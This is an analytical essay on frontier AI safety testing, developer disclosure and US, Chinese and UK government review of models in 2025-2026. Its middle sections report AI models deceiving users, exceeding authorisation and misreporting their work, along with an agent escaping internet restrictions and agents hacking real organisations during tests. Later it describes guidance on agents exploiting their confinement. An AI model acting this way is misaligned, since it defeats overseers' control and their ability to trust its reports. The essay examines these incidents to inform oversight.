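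The same update said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes one company's safety standard depend partly on its least careful competitor. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to reviewers for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds by July 2026. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel shares its concerns. Anthropic's policy change, though, is a matter of public record.

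Sometimes the argument is over the wording of a threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models rated High for cybersecurity, and the group said OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

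OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that this model had reached the High level for hacking, but it applied that level's safeguards as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence about long-range autonomy either, but there it assumed that the model lacked the ability. When tests are inconclusive, the result depends on which assumption the developer makes. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and it cannot tell for certain whether they have crossed the threshold. It says it has applied the safeguards in such cases.

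Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes two similar disputes. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new evaluations after any material increase in performance. It told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the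 limit did not apply to a coding model.

Other models came out with no safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, despite commitments it had made to the Biden administration and at an international summit. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 in April, saying it was not a frontier model. Nolan (2025) found that xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card and said it had run internal evaluations, but gave no details. The companies may still have tested these models, but customers had no way to check.

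### Social harms

Developers write even less about harms that no danger threshold covers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 sources from after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. Annotators scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A 0 meant no mention, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

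Part of that gap comes from how the researchers gathered their sources. They searched for third-party papers on each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail, while a release report scores zero on every topic it skips. The scores also measure how much a source explains, so a detailed account of a bad test could still earn a 3. The 0.77 is puzzling, because the researchers say elsewhere that academic developers' release reports had the highest average, 0.77, and that companies' averaged 0.56. The overall figure may include reports that developers published later.

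The changes over time are better evidence of a motive. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown they could do it. The decline was uneven, and the average across all seven topics rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One said that on the environment companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". Others blamed a shortage of staff and good methods, and the researchers accept that explanation for privacy and labour conditions.

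Outsiders cannot fill every gap in what developers disclose. Only 8.06% of the developers' reports covered the treatment of data workers and moderators, and third parties added almost nothing, since only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. The study also leaves out joint safety evaluations with groups such as UK AISI and METR because those evaluations cover subjects like biosecurity, so it cannot show whether developers test too little for weapons or hacking risks. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

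### Why developers reported bad news in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It confirmed the rating in September. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had shown more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

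OpenAI also disclosed that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Disclosing that delay suggests that OpenAI cared about more than appearances. Anthropic had similarly disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

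These cases show that developers do not always bury or avoid bad news. They cannot show how often developers do so, because nobody can count the findings that developers kept to themselves or never made. The cases also differ in how much the developer gave up by being candid. A Critical rating for hacking is a warning, but it also advertises an exceptionally capable model. A tendency to mislead users has no such appeal, so shelving GPT-6.1 is stronger evidence of restraint. OpenAI still had some commercial reason to shelve it, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. But it did give up an improvement, since Jain said that the model had become less "lazy" about hard tasks. The delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later and was still prone to leaving known obstacles out of its reports. None of the press accounts of the shelving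 gives a test score for GPT-6.1, so it is hard to judge how much OpenAI had fixed.

In the most serious case, outside discovery probably did more than conscience to make OpenAI disclose what had happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The public already knew about the break-in by then, and OpenAI could hardly have hidden its part for long. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's. The timing suggests that one company's exposure encouraged another to come forward, though Anthropic may have been ready to do so anyway. OpenAI also knew that UK AISI was testing Astra and might contradict an overly favourable account of the model.

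Dangers with no identifiable victim lack this check. A hacked company notices and complains, but a voter manipulated by a chatbot may never find out, and a model's ability to help with a biological weapon stays hidden until someone tries to use it. The public depends much more on the developer choosing to look for these risks.

Legal liability gives developers reasons both to be more careful and to disclose less. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent by a group of state attorneys general on 4 August, promises "decisive action to protect our citizens" in response to the Hugging Face attack. A threat like that gives a company reason to test more safely and to report an accident before someone else does. But the letter also quotes OpenAI's own description of one of the models as "even more capable", so a company's lawyers might conclude that it should say less about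 its models. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance, but Gallagher puts its maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company valued at $730 billion.

Reputation is also a weak incentive. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's July safety index with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, but he is promoting his own index. Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not return the survey. Mistral objected that the grading penalises developers who publish their models' weights, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

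Only employees can compare a developer's public claims with what they saw in testing. The Financial Times learned of OpenAI's shortened tests from insiders, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, publicly criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose). Anthropic's policy gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations. It is unclear how much difference employee reports make. There is no sign that the 2025 leak led OpenAI to lengthen its testing, and staff can more easily expose a test that their company cut short than the absence of a test that nobody proposed.

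Reuel and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would legally protect developers that report problems in good faith. This would help a developer that wants to publish but fears a lawsuit. It would do little about a developer that ran 50 trials, saw no problems and truthfully said so, unless the protection applied only to reports that state how much testing the developer did.

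## How government testing can exceed its purpose

A government can test a model for longer than its developer would choose to, and can act on what it finds. This would catch a company that stops testing after 50 trials. But it also gives control of the testing to officials who may want things from the company or its chatbot that have little to do with safety.

Governments overreach in three main ways. They can test a model's opinions as well as its dangerous abilities, use testing to control a company's sales or win concessions, or decide who else may test the model.

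### Testing opinions

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, details the assessment and was the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

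The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which puts inciting subversion and damaging the national image alongside terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Developers write their own test questions, refresh them at least monthly, and have to meet these minimums:

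| Question bank | Smallest size | Questions drawn for a test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last row matters most for political opinion. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so to pass, a chatbot must discuss politics acceptably and cannot simply decline to discuss it.

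Officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator was testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that passing took months of guessing and adjusting. Developers in that position have good reason to filter more than the rules require.

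Chinese users lose access to accurate answers on forbidden subjects, and so may people abroad who use the same models. The public also learns less about safety, because a single pass mark combines political obedience with real hazards. A model that scores 92% could have lost points mostly for subversion or mostly for medical errors. The list of 31 risks has no separate entry for hacking or weapons.

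The Chinese government can reply that it holds chatbots to the same law as newspapers and websites, and that other countries also restrict many of the listed harms, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred. Its numerical pass marks for developers are also public, and few Western governments have published anything as specific.

In the United States, President Trump used the government's purchasing power to influence what models say. Under his order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In it, he cites diversity, equity and inclusion as his example of an ideological dogma, and criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into contracts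 and to ask suppliers for documents such as model cards and acceptable use policies.

This order is much easier to defend than the Chinese rules. Any customer can decide what to buy, and a tax office has good reason not to want a chatbot with political views. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Suppliers can largely comply by disclosing how they instructed a model, and a developer that refuses loses federal contracts but can still sell to everyone else.

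However, an official has to decide what counts as neutral, and the order singles out the dogma of one side. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a pass mark. A supplier that isn't sure what is acceptable may make its model more cautious about race or gender than the government asked. If it sells the same model to everyone, private customers get the cautious version too, although the order does not apply to them.

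The US government has also evaluated the political content of a foreign developer's models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Most of it covered performance, cost and security, but it also measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American models used for comparison. Trump had told the Commerce Department to test for this in his AI Action Plan, published two months earlier.

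CAISI's evaluation is easy to defend because Chinese rules require DeepSeek to shape its political answers. Measuring the effect tells users about state interference they might not notice, and the evaluation did not force anyone to stop using the models. But CAISI tested only for the Chinese government's narratives. A neutral test of propaganda would also have checked whether American models repeat misleading claims from the US government, and a US agency would have found those results awkward to publish. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". His announcement made it harder for readers to tell whether the report was a security warning or an advertisement for American AI, even though CAISI's technical findings may well be sound.

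### The gate that was supposed to be voluntary

The US government took a larger part in testing American models on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order required agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

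Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 45 days.

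This design is fairly restrained. It covers hacking but not opinions, and it limits how long the review can take. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Ten days later, the government put considerable pressure on Anthropic by other means.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government used its export control powers, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this an escalation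 and notes that AI companies must now consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

The government caused the suspension, although its order did not cover American users. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had identified the risk, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique to be asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. After reviewing a demonstration, Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

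Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion. Hacking ability was also a legitimate subject of government concern, since the June order was meant to address it, but the evidence may not have justified the response. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers for weeks before the launch, spending thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. If so, cooperating with government testers did not keep it from losing its main product on a Friday evening three days after launch.

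The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The government had therefore gained influence over future models because of a finding about one technique on one model.

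Anthropic also added safeguards before Fable returned. The Amazon researchers may have found a real weakness, or Anthropic may have been willing to add almost anything to get its product back. The public cannot tell which, because the government has not set out its evidence. Customers went without the model for more than two weeks, and some complained after its return that it performed worse. The new safeguards may explain these complaints, but such complaints are common after any change to a popular model.

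A government that tests a company's models may also have a separate dispute with that company. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that Pete Hegseth, the war secretary, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it insisted on safeguards, and that the dispute led to several lawsuits. A different department issued the June directive, so the dispute may have had no bearing on it. But Anthropic could not rule out a connection, and neither could any developer deciding whether to argue with the Pentagon.

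### How a request becomes an order

On 25 June, while Fable was still unavailable, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

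OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the concern, but a company could also comply purely out of self-interest. Suppose a voluntary review costs a developer five days of sales, while an order to withdraw a model would cost it fifty, counting customers who leave for good. The developer would gain by joining the review if refusing would raise the risk of such an order by more than 10 percentage points (5 divided by 50). Before 12 June, most developers would probably have put that risk near zero. The government's requests have since become harder to refuse, without any change in the law.

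Officials described the arrangement inconsistently. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners with early access to their most capable hacking models. Until then the companies had chosen these partners themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported a White House official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part is voluntary. Yet when the export controls on Fable ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

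Some of Trump's allies thought the government had gone too far. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who argued that the country had set out to win a global race by being pro-innovation and would deviate from that strategy "at our peril". Sacks was defending the industry's freedom to sell and said less about public safety. But he raised a concern that officials have little reason to consider, since they will be blamed for an attack that a released model makes possible but not for the useful work lost when a model is delayed.

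The burden of testing also falls unevenly. The security review that the White House finalised in August applies only to closed models, which developers run on their own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Models with openly downloadable weights are exempt. This has a practical reason, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, but it also makes testing before release more important for open models. The review covers the companies that are easiest to supervise, and a developer could avoid it by publishing its weights.

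### Making the review mandatory

In September 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, announced a bill to replace the voluntary system with a legal requirement. He introduced it with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November as the American AI Security Act. The details below come from MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

| | Executive order of June 2026 | American AI Security Act (bill) |
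|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Who judges the model | NSA director, consulting other officials | NSA, under rules written by the Commerce Department |
| Risks | Hacking | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 |
| Release afterwards | Developer decides | Generally depends on carrying out NSA recommendations |
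| If officials miss the deadline | No provision | Developer may release |

Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans, and submit to review again after any substantial modification.

Gottheimer argues that a developer should not be able to opt out of a check on whether its model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. People outside the company would bear the harm, and they have no say in whether it volunteers. He does not think outside evaluators can do the job instead, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying the aim is to "safely deploy AI, and win the race the right way". The point about clearances is hard to dispute for weapons tests that rely on secret intelligence, but much weaker for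 ordinary hacking tests, where firms such as Irregular already publish useful results.

A common objection to mandatory review is delay. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two smaller GPT-6 models on 22 September and the GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. The gaps of 19 and 56 days were both shorter than the bill's 60-day maximum. OpenAI could have submitted the models in parallel, so the delays would not have added up. But if "substantial modification" covers frequent updates, the NSA could be reviewing several models from each large developer at any time. It would also have to decide whether a security fix counts as a modification, since a review that held up fixes would make customers less safe.

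The bill could also give too much power to one agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch errors. The bill is slightly better because the Commerce Department would write the rules, though in coordination with the NSA. But a mistake under the bill would have much greater consequences, since it could keep a product off the market.

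The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems. It would get early access to every American model that is good at finding software flaws, and could find it useful to exploit some of the flaws these models find before the software's owners can fix them. That would clearly be overreach, though the June order tries to direct the work towards defence by setting up a clearing house to find flaws and distribute fixes.

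Developers might still prefer the bill to what happened in June, because it limits how long reviews can last and lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. In its statement criticising the Fable directive, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But the bill would not remove the government's existing powers, so unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, a model could pass its NSA review and still be withdrawn three days after launch.

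The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Gottheimer would then have to reintroduce it. His party, the Democrats, will have more power by then, having won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup also reports that one business group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to halt the release of AI models that pose catastrophic risks.

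### Deciding who else may test

A government can also reduce scrutiny by keeping other testers away from a model. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites a late September 2026 Politico report. A senior US official, whom Politico did not name, confirmed the request and called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

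Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. This confirms that the British testers lost access, but not that the White House request was the reason. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same month, so any policy of putting American testers first did not always exclude British ones.

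The White House had a reasonable motive. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American companies shared the models with partners. A model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional organisation that holds the model is another place a spy could steal it from. A government might reasonably want a few weeks to repair its own networks, and Britain would probably want the same if the leading developers were British.

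The request concerned the order of testing, which can determine whether the second tester gets a turn before release. If the American review takes the full 30 days allowed under the June order and the developer launches as soon as it ends, UK AISI has no time to test the model. Its deepest tests take several weeks, so even a ten-day gap between the review and the launch would rule some of them out.

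The public then loses the benefit of a second tester. A 50-trial test has about a 61% chance of missing a fault that appears in 1% of trials. If a second tester independently runs another 50 trials, the chance that both miss it falls to 37%. The benefit could be greater in practice, because two institutes rarely choose the same tests or make the same mistakes. Britain also publishes many of its findings, while CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so without the British tester, nobody outside the two governments and the developer might see any official result.

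On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the policy and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried the Reuters account, notes that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. UK AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra around the start of December, so it had access to at least one new American model by then.

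The reversal is reassuring, but it was as informal as the original request. The White House could repeat the request at any time, and the companies would have the same reasons to agree. UK AISI has no right to test American models, and its voluntary agreements are with companies that need the US government's goodwill more than the UK government's.

The same problem could affect private testers. Some of the "trusted partners" that receive models early use them to look for security flaws, so whoever approves the list also influences who can examine the models. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing these partners. Officials could exclude a security firm because it is badly run or because it embarrassed them, and the firm could not show which was the reason.

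### Limits on the tester

Legislators could write the purpose of testing into law, but that alone would have stopped none of the American cases so far. If a statute listed hacking and weapons as the subjects of a review, an official who asked about a chatbot's politics would be breaking the law. But Trump used purchasing rules to police opinion, Lutnick's department used export controls against Fable, and the White House simply asked the companies to hold models back from Britain. A useful statute would also have to limit what the government can do with a test result, for example by barring officials from demanding promises about unrelated models in return for approval.

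Published criteria make overreach easier to see. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency that houses CAISSI, to publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner. It also suggests that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the government's testing standards, with agencies keeping the final decision. These centres do not take money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. They are more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Pentagon funds several of them and they would be checking its work.

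If the NSA released the exact questions in its hacking test, developers could train on them and hostile states would learn what it considers dangerous. It could still publish the kinds of ability it tests for and the consequences of crossing the threshold. But publication is not enough by itself. China publishes its pass marks for political content in more detail than the United States publishes anything about its hacking threshold, and it still requires chatbots to give approved answers about history.

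Deadlines prevent officials from blocking a model by never finishing the review. The American AI Security Act would let the developer go ahead if the government is late. But a slow or understaffed agency could then let a dangerous model through, and a developer might gain by submitting its model at a busy time or answering questions slowly. Legislators could pause the deadline while the agency waits for information from the developer, provided that officials could not keep requesting more just to prolong the review.

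A developer also needs somewhere to appeal. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that the directive against Fable cited "emerging and foundational technologies". That phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered, on national security grounds, to sell its American wind farm projects. The court said that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. An AI developer could ask for the same, though a court might not treat the right to sell a model to foreigners the way it treats ownership of a wind farm.

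Ralls waited almost two years for that ruling. Anthropic got Fable back in less than three weeks by negotiating. Few companies would go to court if it meant leaving their best model off the market until 2028. An appeal would have to be about as fast as a deal to be worth using. A panel of judges or technical experts with security clearances could see the secret evidence and rule within, say, ten days. It could also publish a short summary of its reasons, so the public would learn whether the government had found a serious danger or had only been bargaining.

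## Why government testers may stay silent or depend on the firms

A government tester can find a serious fault and tell nobody, or avoid looking hard enough to find one. When officials are too strict, someone has reason to complain, such as a developer whose product is kept off the market. But when they keep quiet about a fault, the people at risk don't know they have anything to complain about.

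Economists' best-known explanation is capture, in which a checker comes to serve the organisations it checks, or its funders, instead of the public. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of the theory, argued that industries usually get the regulation they want because they care about it far more than anyone else does. Suppose lenient testing costs each of 300 million people one dollar and earns five developers $60 million each. Nobody will lobby over a dollar, but each developer can spend millions on lobbying and still come out ahead. Stigler's evidence included American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Limits were generally higher where farmers used more trucks, and where railways hauled freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

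Stigler mostly had in mind regulators that control prices or decide who may enter a market. A developer has less to gain from influencing a testing body that cannot block a release, but it would still benefit if that body tested lightly, kept bad results private or found fault mainly with competitors.

A government tester may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to lobbying. A bad result may embarrass the tester's minister, its department may be responsible for promoting the industry, or security rules may forbid publication. The tester may also depend too heavily on the developer's models, former staff and test methods to risk a dispute. In 2026 the American centre, CAISI, faced all of these pressures.

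### CAISSI's record in 2026

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. When Howard Lutnick renamed the old AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he said the new centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported. This gave the same officials the job of finding faults in American models and of helping them succeed. Similarly, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because of that conflict.

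The centre lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days because of his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall's departure was confirmed on 20 July. The administration gave no reason, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over temporarily, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

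Burns's removal looks like the reverse of capture, because the White House treated a link to a developer as a reason to get rid of him. The motive may have been less principled, since the administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time. Either way, the case illustrates a hiring problem, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them. A government that refuses to hire them will have weaker testers, but if it does hire them, it has to worry about old loyalties and where they might work next.

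The centre stopped publishing its assessments of models before Fall left. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop while agencies implemented Trump's June order on AI security. The centre kept testing models internally. The White House also made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but the Associated Press also found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

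OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve the centre's power, and it publicly called for the centre to get more money and responsibility. That makes it less likely that developers had captured the centre and wanted it silent. The Journal instead describes a struggle inside the government. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security considerations to play a bigger role in evaluation, while other officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

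OpenAI was plausibly defending a tester it found comfortable, which could be a sign of capture. It had worked with the centre since the Biden administration, and the alternative was a review led by the NSA, which might delay its products. But a company can want a familiar tester without wanting a weak one, and a company that wanted no scrutiny could have stayed out of the argument.

Capture theory better explains what the centre published before it went quiet. NDTV names two assessments, of GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai and of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and both models compete with American products. David Sacks has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of being a "duopoly" that wants to eliminate open-source competition. Stigler would have expected established firms to welcome official reports on their rivals' faults. Another, more innocent explanation is that anyone can download these Chinese models,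 so the centre can test them without asking permission and publish the results without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Even so, there is a political incentive to publish the results, as Lutnick's boast about the earlier DeepSeek evaluation showed.

Officials may also have more personal reasons for silence. Lutnick publicly vouched for Claude Fable 5 when the export controls ended. If CAISI's staff later found a serious flaw in it, publishing the finding would contradict the head of their own department. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders would have difficulty knowing if it had.

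On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics told the news agency that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They could be right, since a neglected office inside NIST has little influence. But informal reporting leaves few records, so Congress would struggle to find out later whether someone in the White House had asked for findings to be changed.

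Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said that the administration was making model safety a national security matter, which overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An agency with those priorities could be excellent at testing for cyberattacks but never test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a depressed teenager.

### Guidance without results

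CAISSI still contributed to some published guidance. It helped to develop ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on 16 October 2026. The practices, summarised in the National Law Review, define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the event would usually be an ordinary security breach.

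The advice is that developers should assume agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their own confinement, and should keep agents away from the logs that record what they do. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, check important facts with people and with models from a different family, and confirm before restarting that the new controls would have caught the problem. Developers had an obvious use for this guidance because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face three months earlier.

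The practices also include voluntary reporting by developers to CAISSI and the NSA of incidents and near misses. These reports could alert the government to dangers that no single company can see, but the public may never learn of them because the practices include public disclosure only where it is required.

On 24 November CAISSI asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra help a model gives people beyond what they could already do.) Earlier in the year it had consulted on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Other testers can use this work to improve their methods, but it doesn't assess any company's product, so a civilian agency can publish such guidance without embarrassing a minister or upsetting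 a developer.

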